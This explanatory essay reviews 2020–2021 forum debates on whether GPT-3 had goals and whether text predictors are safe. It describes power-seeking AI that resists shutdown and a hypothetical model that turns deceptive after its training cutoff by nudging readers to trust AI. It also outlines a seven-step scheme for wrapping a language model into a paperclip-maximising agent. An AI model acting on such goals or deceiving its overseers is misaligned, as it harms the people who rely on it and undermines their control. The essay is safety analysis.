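# Did GPT-3 Have Goals? How Alignment Forum Writers Applied Tests of Goal-Directedness to a Language Model, 2020–2021

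## What GPT-3 was and why people asked whether it had goals

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced it in May 2020. Some of the people who followed it most closely wrote on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, three discussion sites whose contributors had spent years thinking about the risks from advanced AI, mostly from machines that pursue goals. It was unclear whether anything GPT-3 did counted as pursuing a goal.

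It was also unclear what having goals meant, so people disagreed about the definition as well as about GPT-3 itself. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page defines goal-directedness as the property of "aiming at some goal" and acknowledges that the idea still needs formalising.

### The model and its training

OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the paper, that was ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general kind. GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its predictions depend only on the text inside a window of 2,048 tokens, very roughly 1,500 English words.

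GPT-3 was trained on text that people had already written, and its own output never affected which text came next. Filtered pages from a large web crawl covering 2016 to 2019 made up 60% of the training mix. A more selective set of web pages made up 22%, and the rest came from two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Training used 300 billion tokens in total. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of the filtered crawl.

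The training objective is the quantity that all this training improves. For GPT-3 it is the average of a penalty over N tokens of text, and training makes it as small as it can:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t, and pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives that token after processing the earlier tokens in the window. L is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. If that token is "man", the penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, whatever those continuations are. For example, if "man" follows some opening six times in ten and "woman" four times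 in ten, the best probabilities are exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

The training objective also treats all tokens alike. Brown and colleagues listed this as a limitation because the objective doesn't distinguish important predictions from unimportant ones. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*: a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, improves a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. (The penalty is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2.)

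Gwern based a larger argument on such small differences. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. The remaining error comes from harder things: whether a character is still alive ten sentences later, whether ice cream melts in a freezer, what the guests at a dinner are scheming about. People predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character, and he argued that a model could match them only by acquiring most of what we call understanding. He admitted that he had long found this argument logical but unconvincing, and that GPT-3's results shifted his view. Someone can accept his argument about abilities and still doubt that a model with those abilities would have goals.

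### From predictions to text

A predictor only outputs probabilities. To generate text, someone has to run it in a sampling loop, which draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the predictor again.

Brown and colleagues used the prompt "The detective was a" in one of their tests, and it can serve as an example here with invented probabilities. On the first pass, the model gives 0.20 to "man", 0.08 to "woman", 0.03 to "former", and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The loop draws a token at random in those proportions and gets "former". On the second pass, the model receives "The detective was a former" and gives 0.15 to "police", which the loop draws. On the third pass, the model gives 0.70 to "officer", and the loop draws that. The probability of getting "The detective was a former police officer" this way is 0.03 × 0.15 × 0.70, or about 0.3%. If the first draw had been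 "man", the second pass would have started from different text, and "police" might have had almost no chance.

The parameters stay the same from pass to pass, and only the growing text carries over. The random draw happens outside the model, and users can replace it, as Brown and colleagues often did. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the listed answers. For many free-form answers, they used beam search, keeping the four most probable partial answers at each step. GPT-3's behavior therefore depends partly on the procedure someone chose for turning its probabilities into answers.

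The prompt matters at least as much. Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83% of them a male word was more likely to come next than a female one. When they inserted "competent" before the occupation, the average log ratio of female to male word probabilities, which is negative when male words are more likely, fell from −1.11 to −2.14.

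Prompts can also set a task. In a test called LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the bare passage shows that exactly one word should follow. GPT-3 got 76.2% right from the bare passages. When the prompt began with several worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format ("Alice went to visit her friend", a blank, then "Bob"), it got 86.4%. With a single example it got 72.5%, which was worse than with none. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this in-context learning, in which one model performs many tasks without any update to its parameters. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from such examples or recognises one it had seen in training.

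Given the opening of an interview or a confession, GPT-3 can continue the text in the voice of a simulated character with opinions and wishes. In a LessWrong thread about GPT-3, one participant quoted a passage in which the model, prompted to write about itself, produced the claim "I have trained myself to recognize hack language". In fact, OpenAI had trained it on a fixed body of text. Such first-person statements are continuations of a prompt, and they are poor evidence about what the model is or wants.

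The GPT-3 of 2020 was what people now call a base model. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, not to follow instructions or earn rewards. The paper that introduced GPT-3 already contrasted prediction with the pursuit of goals. It suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just ...", and it named reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, as one way to build them.

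### Why goals mattered

Forum writers had already discussed that contrast, and much of their worry about AI depended on it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) described an argument he often heard in conversation, which he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against us.

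The usual argument for why such a system would be adversarial, and not just a little disappointing, is that it would seek power. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any long-term project, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire or keep them and to resist anyone who tried to take them away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this claim its standard form under the name instrumental convergence. In his best-known example, a factory AI with the goal of maximising paperclip production converts the Earth into paperclips. Shah regarded the pursuit of power as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not part of its definition. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, later narrowed the claim to systems whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which follow their reasoning through even when it leads somewhere extreme.

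Shah was clarifying the argument more than attacking it. He wrote in the comments that he agreed with it, provided that the AI has goals. The condition matters because knowing a system's goal lets us predict what it will do in situations nobody has observed. He illustrated this with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches through the possible continuations of the game for a winning line, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. Their play is identical until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then plays the new game perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone, so only the searching program looks as if it was trying to win. The fear that an AI will stop people from switching it off is also a prediction about a new situation, and it depends on the AI being more like the searching program than the table.

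Forum writers used three terms for different kinds of AI system. An agent chooses its actions to achieve a goal. A tool carries out the task its user sets and has no goal of its own. An oracle only answers questions.

In a 2020 LessWrong question, *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, the asker listed terms from the field (goals, utility functions, deception, tool AI, oracle AI) and reported seeing "none of these things" in GPT-3. GPT-3 was a huge model for predicting text, and anyone who wanted to describe it in terms of goals and intentions would first have to show that those terms applied. The EA Forum post *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* took GPT-3 as strong evidence that disasters of the paperclip kind are not especially hard to avoid. The first post is about whether the field's existing concepts describe GPT-3 at all, while the second is about whether GPT-3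 is a reason to worry less.

### What a system was selected for and what it wants

The debate about GPT-3 depends on a distinction that Ngo drew in a September 2020 essay on goals and agency. A system's design objective is what a person or process selected or designed it to do well. The system's own goal, if it has one, is what it wants to achieve. People easily confuse the two because they often coincide in everyday human cases.

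Ngo gave the example of insects, which evolved instincts that make their complex, hierarchical societies work. An ant doesn't need a conception of the colony's success to do its part. Ngo called this "competence without comprehension", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and thought it also described the image classifiers of the day and probably the game-playing systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. In a more worrying case, an AI could trade shares brilliantly and gather a great deal of power for whoever ran it, without having power as a goal or understanding what its trades do to society.

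GPT-3's design objective is known exactly, since it is the formula for L(θ) above, but the formula does not show whether the trained model has a goal. The model might have no goal, the goal of predicting well, or some other goal that training happened to produce. These possibilities could lead to different behaviour. Given the chance, a system that wanted low prediction error would have a reason to make the text around it easier to predict, for instance by steering a conversation into repetition, whereas a system that training had merely selected for low error would not. The training objective gave no direct reward for such steering, because the model's output never influenced the text during training.

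The statement "GPT-3 was only trained to predict" describes the design objective. Drawing a conclusion from it about the model's own goals requires a further step, and people disagreed about whether that step was justified.

### The main texts, 2018 to 2021

The writing falls into two strands, one about what goal-directedness is and one about GPT-3. In order of appearance:

- December 2018: Shah followed *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.
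- February 2019: Ngo published *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3. The forum posts about whether it had goals, and whether it was reassuring, began in the months that followed.
- June 2020: Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang opened a series of exploratory posts, *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020).
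- September 2020: Ngo published his essay on goals and agency.
- November 2020: Shimi made the case for the research topic in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020).
- January 2021: Shimi, Campolo and Collman published *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, "the 2021 review" from here on.
- March 2021: Katja Grace answered Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.
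- August 2021: Jack Koch, posting as jbkjr, published *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, on Dennett's idea that we predict some systems best by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Ngo mentored the work and Shimi commented on drafts.

In their 2021 review, which appeared eight months after GPT-3, Shimi, Campolo and Collman used five tests to compare proposed definitions of goal-directedness. They did not test GPT-3 itself.

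## The argument that a text predictor has no goals and is therefore safe

*Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, a question posted in 2020, said that nobody had yet shown that the alignment field's concepts applied to GPT-3. The asker did not claim to have looked inside the model and found no goals. The asker granted that alignment researchers had produced some real mathematics, including work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A huge text predictor might be understandable in cognitive terms, but the asker saw "no reason to expect" it.

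The asker, who admitted to not following the field in any depth, also asked whether anyone could interpret bigger systems of the same type as having goals or intentions. People were speculating that those systems might amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

### The graphing calculator

One reply was that the complaint was unfair, because GPT-3 was far too stupid to simulate its users well enough to talk its way out of confinement, and the point of AI safety is to prepare for smart systems.

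Another participant doubted that this way of talking made sense, and gave a deliberately silly example about graphing calculators. In the example, your calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to notice that murdering you would help it achieve its goal of multiplying numbers. If engineers keep improving calculators without aligning their goals, some future calculator will kill you. Something is obviously wrong with this argument, but the participant found it hard to say exactly what, and suspected that the problem was the use of words like "goals" and "stupidity".

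Engineers built the calculator to multiply numbers. In Ngo's terms, this is a design objective, and a better calculator would multiply faster without caring whether anyone let it multiply. To say that only stupidity stops the calculator from plotting a murder is to assume that it already wants something and lacks only the intelligence to get it. To say that GPT-3 is safe only because it is stupid is to make the same assumption, that it already wants something, perhaps low prediction error, and can't yet act on it.

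The analogy does not show that the assumption is wrong about GPT-3. The person who proposed it said only that some of the safety discussion might have a similar problem, though "certainly a less obvious one". Daniel Kokotajlo, another LessWrong contributor, replied that we know how a calculator works and can be sure it has no goals, but that nobody could say the same of GPT-3.

The participant who came up with the calculator example saw GPT-3 simply as a model that is good at producing text nobody would be surprised to find on the internet. More parameters and more data would make the text even less surprising. In this participant's view, the dangers come mostly from people, who might misuse the model or build more dangerous systems from it. The participant knew that others had arguments about goal-seeking processes arising inside trained networks, but didn't feel able to follow them and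 conceded that it was perhaps unfair to start out sceptical.

Someone could doubt that GPT-3 had goals without concluding that it was safe. A further comment compared GPT-3 to Azathoth, the mindless god of H. P. Lovecraft's stories, whose name LessWrong writers use for evolution. Evolution has no goals, yet it produces results that nobody would choose. The comment's example was someone who thinks they are selecting chickens for egg production and gets chickens that kill their cage-mates. It also likened some safety researchers to ancient Greeks who theorised about Zeus and Athena and would have misunderstood a mindless god. The comparison with evolution fits GPT-3's training better than it fits the trained model, since training does the selecting, but the worry about unwanted by-products applies to the model too.

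One alignment researcher replied to the question in the thread's title that their work on abstraction was meant to explain why systems quite unlike a human brain end up recognising similar categories, such as dogs and trees. That work could be relevant to GPT-3 whether or not GPT-3 had goals.

### Three claims in the argument

To get from doubts like these to the conclusion that text predictors are safe, someone has to accept three claims:

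1. GPT-3 has no goals of its own.
2. Larger models that developers train in the same way, only to predict text, will have no goals either.
3. A system with no goals of its own is not dangerous in the way that alignment researchers feared.

*Building AGI Using Language Models* makes perhaps the bluntest claims about GPT-3 and its successors. It says that neither GPT-3 nor "any potential future GPT-x" remembers past interactions or can follow goals or maximise utility. It compares GPT-3 to AlphaGo and Deep Blue, which play Go and chess at or above human level and, it says, are not about to turn the Earth into paperclips.

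But the essay then describes how people might build something more dangerous with such a model. A Go program has information only about Go, whereas natural language encodes information about the entire world. A good enough language model would therefore contain a model of the world, which someone might use to build a primitive AGI. The essay treats this as a thought experiment. GPT-3 wasn't good enough at modelling the world, and the method depends on bigger models being much better at it. Still, if the method worked, the system people built around the predictor might have many goals even though the predictor itself had none.

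The claim about danger is close to true by definition if it covers only AIs that seize power to achieve their goals, but then it tells us much less about safety in general. Ngo listed three ways AIs might end up with too much power over people. They might pursue power as a means to something else, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because people handed it to them. An AI without goals wouldn't do either of the first two, but people could still hand it power.

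The writer who came up with the calculator example didn't hold the broad claim either, and expected misuse and dangerous follow-on systems. In a later LessWrong post, another writer made the narrower claim that future GPT models won't kill you by default, because they don't "want" anything, but warned that developers could probably get to AGI fairly easily by training such a model further with rewards.

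### Ngo's reason for thinking that scale alone won't produce goals

The claim about larger models is a forecast, and GPT-3's apparent lack of goals is weak evidence for it. Many of GPT-3's abilities appeared unexpectedly with scale, and goals might too. Ngo gave a reason to think otherwise in his September 2020 essay. He argued that agency, the ability to pursue large-scale goals, consists of a set of abilities that a system has to develop during training (he listed six, including planning). In his view, intelligence alone does not produce agency, which "won't arise without selection for it".

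Language models were one of his examples. The best ones could already answer a wide range of questions, and he could imagine further training enabling them to answer questions that no human could, while they still lacked all six abilities. He compared them to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful cognition but isn't very goal-directed itself.

Ngo also drew on Moravec's paradox, which holds that the mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. For example, playing strong chess proved easier for machines than walking across a cluttered room. If the pattern holds, it may be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one that has goals and desires like ours. Ngo suggested that we see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked because our ancestors survived by acting on what they understood, but that the two might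 be separate in a machine. He thought that even systems trained by reinforcement learning might not develop full agency if their training consisted mainly of answering questions.

The visual system supports the forecast better than Moravec's paradox does. The paradox is a rough pattern in what engineers have found easy and hard, and it isn't obvious that having desires is a skill of the kind it covers. The visual system shows that sophisticated cognition and goals can be separate, but it is part of an animal that has goals and acts on what it sees. A language model without goals could likewise become part of a larger system that has them, a possibility that *Building AGI Using Language Models* describes.

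The main difficulty is that training on text may select for planning, or weighing up consequences, even though nobody intended it to. GPT-3's training selected for low prediction error and kept whatever internal processes helped to lower it. Ngo's principle therefore supports the forecast only if planning doesn't help a model predict text. Much of the disagreement about larger models is about whether it helps.

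Ngo himself gave reasons to expect other kinds of training to produce agentic AI. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended environment. If developers train AIs in complex simulated worlds or through long conversations, training will tend to favour AIs that plan over long periods, because they will do better. Competition between AIs would probably strengthen this tendency, since each would need to adapt its plans to the others.

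Developers might also prefer agentic systems if several kinds of training turn out to work. Ngo compared two question-answering systems. One is just good at answering questions accurately, while the other has the goal of helping its users understand the world and may find ways to do so that nobody trained it to use. The second could be much more useful, so companies would have a commercial reason to build it. He thought most safety researchers would want the less agentic kind first, so that people could use it to help align more agentic systems later.

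Ngo's support for the argument was therefore conditional. He gave a reason to expect that a bigger GPT-3 would still lack goals, but he expected developers to do more than make GPT-3 bigger.

### No final goal, and harder to control for that reason

meanderingmoose, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, accepted that GPT-3 has no final goal and drew nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. The post, *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, starts from the assumption behind Bostrom's paperclip example, that whoever builds an AGI gets to put a goal into it. Its author was not sure that this is possible, and marked the whole argument as low confidence.

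The post contrasts two routes to general intelligence. In one, developers take a system like AlphaGo and replace the Go board with the natural world and winning with making paperclips. It would be easy to give this system a final goal, but meanderingmoose doubted that it would ever become intelligent. Training works well in Go because every stone on the board affects who wins, so the program can find small changes that improve its play. Most of the world has almost nothing to do with paperclips, so a system that improved only by making more of them would have no reason to develop the concept of a dog, for example. Without thousands of such concepts, it would never understand the world well enough to take it over.

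On the other route, developers build a system whose training improves its model of the world and isn't tied to any particular task. Human infants seem to learn this way. They learn about objects, concepts and language within a couple of years, and hunger and thirst influence their behaviour without determining what they learn. According to the post, GPT-3 was the closest system to this in 2020. It could write stories and poems and attempt arithmetic because these are all part of modelling text.

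But nobody can write a rule into such a system. Suppose OpenAI had wanted GPT-3 always to portray humans favourably. Before training, the model has no concept of a human or of a favourable portrayal, so the rule would have nothing to refer to. After training, it presumably has something like those concepts, but they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody understands well enough to edit. The developers could remove unflattering material from the training text, such as everything about the Second World War, but they couldn't censor the natural world in the same way, and the model might still write something unkind.

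The remaining option is what the post calls pressures, which make the desired behaviour likely but cannot guarantee it. Developers could strengthen the model's associations between "human" and positive words, or filter out sentences that pair "human" with negative ones. Hunger works in roughly the same way in people, who nearly always eat but can choose not to. For future systems with cameras, microphones and some means of acting on the world, meanderingmoose expected finding the right combination of pressures to be harder than choosing the right final goal.

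The argument about control is a good one, but the two routes are less distinct than they look. According to the post, infant-like systems do without gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting parameters in whatever direction reduces a measured error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 by gradient descent on an exactly specified objective, as AlphaGo's developers did with AlphaGo. The objectives differ in breadth, since predicting text draws on nearly every subject and winning at Go draws on one.

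The post also uses "final goal" to mean what a developer trains a system to do well, which is Ngo's "design objective". In his terms, the post claims that GPT-3's design objective was not tied to a narrow task. This could be true even if training had given the model goals of its own, so the post gives weaker support to the claim that GPT-3 lacks goals than its wording suggests.

It also doesn't mention that a trained model can be controlled by training it further, rewarding the outputs that people like. Such training would address the problem of the favourable portrait fairly directly, since people can reward a flattering sentence without defining flattery or finding it among the parameters. But a model trained this way is no longer a pure predictor, so the argument that predictors lack goals no longer applies to it.

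### Asking a simulated human

Of the 2020 posts discussed here, the EA Forum post that asked whether GPT-3 was the death of the paperclip maximiser comes closest to a broad claim of safety, though it doesn't rely on GPT-3's lack of goals. Its author reasoned that because GPT-3 could imitate human writing very well, a similar model could perhaps imitate people's common sense, their grasp of what a request really means, and their ethical judgement. An AI could then consult a simulated person, or a panel of them, before acting. In the post's example, the AI checks whether Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain from *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips, and finds that he would not.

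The author expected this only to prevent disastrous decisions, not to produce the best possible ones. An advantage is that nobody would first have to write down a complete theory of ethics that everyone accepts, which may be impossible.

In the only reply to the post, a commenter questioned its definition of a paperclip maximiser as an AI that causes disaster because it has a poor model of human psychology and ethics. The commenter thought that a powerful AI might model our preferences well, but that researchers lack a precise way to make it care about them, and quoted the phrase "The Genie knows, but doesn't care." But the commenter also thought that if language modelling turned out to be easier than other AI tasks, this would improve the prospects for schemes such as iterated distillation and amplification. In that scheme, a person works with AI assistants on hard problems, and developers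 then train a new AI to reproduce what the team can do.

The objection applies more to the AI that acts than to the predictor it consults. A language model might report Picard's disapproval accurately without having any goals. Somebody still has to build an acting system that asks the question honestly, treats the answer as binding and doesn't look for a wording that gets a yes. GPT-3 made the predictor more believable, but safety researchers were more worried about the acting system.

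The same disagreement came up on LessWrong in an exchange about tool AI. One participant said that hardly anyone had ever disputed that tools without goals are possible, but that it was arguable whether they are easier to build than agents. The participant thought the important question was whether such tools could solve the problem of getting an AI to adopt our values, and could not see how GPT-3 was evidence that they could.

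Some people found GPT-3's imitation of humans reassuring. In an EA Forum discussion of how a future GPT might become an AGI, one commenter expected basic drives such as self-preservation to take over once it did. Another asked where those drives would come from. This second commenter suggested that because a trained GPT-3 produces human-like text, a more capable version might behave in human-like ways, and most humans don't pursue goals with the single-mindedness that makes the paperclip AI frightening, though they do try to preserve themselves. Unlike the claim that predictors have no goals, this argument allows that the model may have goals like ours, and it is reassuring only if those goals are moderate.

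### Later and more careful versions

The question was still open in September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared, when someone asked for "Any writeups on GPT agency?" in a post listed on LessWrong's *GPT* page. Two later proposals keep the central idea of the 2020 argument but fix different parts of it.

In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), the writer known as porby calls a system goal agnostic if, roughly, it has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it. With the right prompt, GPT-3 will write as a schemer who wants to rule the world. Anyone who says that GPT-3 has no goals has to explain this away, but porby's definition allows it, because the scheming depends on the prompt and a different prompt would produce a saint or a soup recipe. A preference that persisted whatever the prompt was would count against goal agnosticism, for example if the schemer,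 the saint and the soup recipe were all subtly written to keep the model running.

This definition makes the claim that GPT-3 has no goals more precise, and someone could in principle test the claim by comparing the model's behaviour over many prompts. But a model prompted to scheme could still cause harm. If it were capable enough, it could give a malicious user very good plans, and the user could connect those plans to something that carries them out. The definition also doesn't guarantee that any particular kind of training produces a goal-agnostic system.

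The other proposal is Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is designed to explain the world from observations, not to act in it. A world model generates theories that might account for the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them and the system avoids becoming overconfident in one.

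A Scientist AI differs from GPT-3, which estimates what a person would write next. Bengio and colleagues regard imitating people as dangerous in itself, because people have goals and a good imitator may pick them up, including the wish to survive. If someone has written that a bridge is safe, a GPT-style model learns that people write such sentences, whereas a Scientist AI should treat the sentence as an observation to explain. The bridge may be safe, or the writer may have been trying to sell it.

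They also proposed using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This resembles the EA Forum proposal to consult Captain Picard, but the test is the action's likely harm rather than whether a particular person would approve of it. The guardrail still depends on developers connecting it to their agents and not overriding it.

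In 2020 the sceptics were making a claim about GPT-3, a model OpenAI had already trained to predict text. Bengio and colleagues treat the absence of goals as something engineers would have to design for, using a different training method from GPT-3's, rather than assuming that ordinary language models lack goals.

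## Replies: goals cannot be ruled out, and a predictor without goals can still be dangerous

Few people who replied to this argument tried to show that GPT-3 had goals. Some pointed out that nobody knew enough about the model to say that it had none. Others were willing to grant that it had none, but doubted that its successors would also lack goals, or that a lack of goals made a system safe.

### What the training data leaves open

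Kokotajlo replied to the graphing-calculator example that people understand GPT-3 less well than they understand a calculator. Engineers write a calculator's program themselves, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote only GPT-3's training procedure, which then set the parameters. Kokotajlo argued that all anyone knew about the result was that training had reinforced correct predictions of words from the internet and discouraged incorrect ones. It was therefore "entirely possible" that GPT-3 had a model of the world, goals, or both, or that a later version would.

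He was fairly confident that a network of this kind would eventually acquire a model of the world if developers kept making it bigger and training it longer on more text, but he was "rather uncertain" about the arguments that it would also behave in a goal-directed way.

Even a good model of the world worried him, because infinitely many such models predict any given body of text equally well but differ in their predictions of what comes next. L(θ) depends only on the probabilities that a model gives at positions in the training text, so two models that give the same probabilities there have the same L, however much they differ elsewhere.

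Suppose model A continues any news report the way a journalist would. Model B does the same for every report in the training text, but if a report is dated after 2019, when GPT-3's web crawl ended, B favours continuations that would make readers trust AI systems more. Nobody could tell A from B by measuring their error on the training text.

Which model training actually finds depends on what Kokotajlo called the implicit prior, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data just as well. He was most worried about a prior like the universal prior, an idealised rule that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some alignment researchers argue that the programs with the most weight could contain agents of their own, which would predict accurately until they had something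 to gain from a wrong prediction. Kokotajlo expected "doom" if GPT-3's implicit prior was anything like this one. He thought it probably wasn't, but that similar worries might still apply. (Another worry in the field was that training could produce a learned internal optimiser, a network that searches for outputs that do well by some objective of its own.)

The argument shows that low error on the training text cannot prove that GPT-3 has no goals, but it gives no reason to think that a model like B is likely. The same reasoning allows for a GPT-3 that behaves oddly only on Tuesdays, a possibility nobody worries about. A defender of the predictor view can also point out that GPT-3 handled thousands of new prompts much as it handled familiar text, which is what we would expect from A. This is good evidence about ordinary prompts, but weaker evidence about situations unlike anything in the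 training text, such as those that a far more capable successor might face.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines two ways to find out whether a model has goals, testing it on more inputs and looking inside it. It finds technical and conceptual problems with both and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, Kokotajlo's view needs changing too, because he wrote as if GPT-3 either had goals or didn't and people couldn't see which.

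He and the person who asked the original question disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. Someone describing GPT-3 can reasonably ask for proof that words like "goals" apply to it. But for someone deciding whether to build a much bigger model, a danger that nobody can rule out may be reason enough for caution.

### Why successors might be agents

Ngo thought a bigger GPT-3 might well lack goals, but he expected open-ended training environments, competition between AIs and commercial demand to push developers towards systems that plan. He replied only indirectly to the forecast about larger models, because he left open whether scaling up prediction alone would ever produce goals.

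Ngo also explained how such systems could end up with goals that span decades or the whole world. No training task is that large, so training won't directly select for these goals. But he thought that an agent's goals are built from its concepts, which can extend to new situations. If training always rewards an agent for accumulating resources in a simulation, the agent might learn the goal of amassing as many resources as possible and carry it over into the real world. Similarly, humans evolved in small communities, yet some now try to influence what happens centuries from now. Ngo expected developers to encourage this kind of generalisation, because an AI that runs a company has to weigh consequences over years.

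He also thought that a group of AIs could act as a single agent even if none of its members was very agentic, especially if they had trained mostly to cooperate. He was less sure about the effect of competition, which would reward individual planning but also make the group less unified. In humans, interaction among many agents had even produced altruism.

The commercial part of the argument depends on Ngo's assumption that alignment problems wouldn't become serious until developers were close to AGI. If agents misbehaved badly early on, companies might prefer less agentic systems.

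Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was more hopeful, partly because he did expect problems to show up early. In a 2020 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, he argued that an AI's goals and abilities tend to take shape together during training. Someone who trained a house-cleaning robot purely to minimise dust, for example, would notice the mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. A catastrophe would require that training methods that looked promising produce a murderous system, and that people miss the problem until they had built one. He doubted both, although he still considered AI safety a high priority.

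This is a defence of optimism about agents, so it doesn't depend on whether predictors have goals. It works well for a robot that knocks over vases in front of its developers, but less well for a system like model B, whose behaviour during training gives no sign of what it will do later.

### Building an agent around a predictor

Other critics were willing to assume that GPT-3 and its successors would have no goals. The simplest remaining danger is misuse. A person who wants to commit fraud supplies the goal and needs the model only to write convincing emails. Defenders of the predictor view can accept this, since alignment researchers were mostly worried about AIs that work against everyone, including the people who run them.

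The proposal in *Building AGI Using Language Models* is harder to set aside. "A world model alone does not an agent make", its author wrote, and then described what someone would have to add:

1. **Predictions about the world.** Describe a series of events to the language model in plain English and ask what happens next.
2. **A goal.** Choose something to maximise, such as the number of paperclips. Simply asking the model for the best action probably won't work, because it can't consider enough of the possibilities at once.
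3. **Options.** Give the model a prompt such as "I am in situation xyz. Here is a list of things I could do:" and collect its suggestions.
4. **Results.** Describe a possible course of action, such as spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, and ask how many paperclips this would produce.
5. **Search.** Repeat the questions about options and results to explore many possible futures, and choose the first action that leads to the best results on average. The essay suggests Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves.
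6. **Action.** Ask the model to break the chosen action into smaller steps and translate these into code or keystrokes for a computer to carry out.
7. **Memory.** Turn whatever happens into text, have the model summarise the important parts, and start again from the new situation.

In its simplest form, the search step estimates the value of an action a by averaging over K imagined futures that begin with it:

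Q(a) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ(a)

Here Rₖ(a) is the number of paperclips at the end of the k-th future, and the program picks the action with the largest Q. Suppose it has $100 and considers four futures for each of two actions. Buying paperclips yields 10,000 in every future, so Q is 10,000. Buying a second-hand machine that bends wire yields none in two futures, 30,000 in the third and 50,000 in the fourth, so Q is 20,000 and the program buys the machine.

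The language model only continues text here. The goal comes from the word "paperclips" in the questions and from the instruction to pick the largest number. If the developer changes the word to "staples", the same model will serve a different goal. Like the program in Shah's noughts-and-crosses example that searches for a winning line, the program as a whole will find a new plan if circumstances change.

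The essay conceded that nobody knew how good a language model would have to be for this to work. The quality of the plans would also be limited, because the model would predict roughly what an average person on the internet expects to happen. Searching through thousands of futures might partly make up for this, but it could also pick out the cases where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

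A defender could argue, in the spirit of *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*, that an agent built this way would at least understand people, but the program above ranks futures by paperclips alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has noted that when a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes, even if people care about them. The developer could add a question about whether people would object to a plan, but the system's safety would then depend on how well that check worked.

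Developers might also sell a system without a reliable check. One LessWrong commenter noted that GPT-3 could write a working app from a short prompt but wasn't very reliable at inferring what users really wanted. The commenter concluded that less dependable systems might sometimes be easier to build and more useful than well-aligned ones.

### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

Someone later asked on the EA Forum why a language model would ever start trying to achieve things in the real world instead of just continuing to output text. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with five ways this could happen.

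Christiano thought that, in practice, a language model most often behaves as if it had goals because it imitates people. A model that continues people's text well will often produce what someone pursuing a goal would write. He saw little danger in this as long as the model imitates someone with good intentions. Another commenter added that even a model imitating someone with bad intentions won't take superhumanly clever actions. The person who had asked the question objected that imitating what an agent writes isn't the same as acting, and wanted to understand "that very jump". Part of the answer is that people turn the model's text into actions by connecting it to an email account or a program that runs code.

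A user can also prompt a model for the actions that would have led to a given outcome. Christiano's example was "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____", where X is whatever the user wants. The asker thought this would produce an oracle that helps a person or company act, which could be dangerous but wouldn't make the model an actor. One commenter gave about a 45% chance that this approach is much safer than reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns which actions lead to poor results as well as good ones, and only the user's request steers it towards the good ones. Another commenter replied that a simulated agent might be almost as dangerous as a model that is itself an agent.

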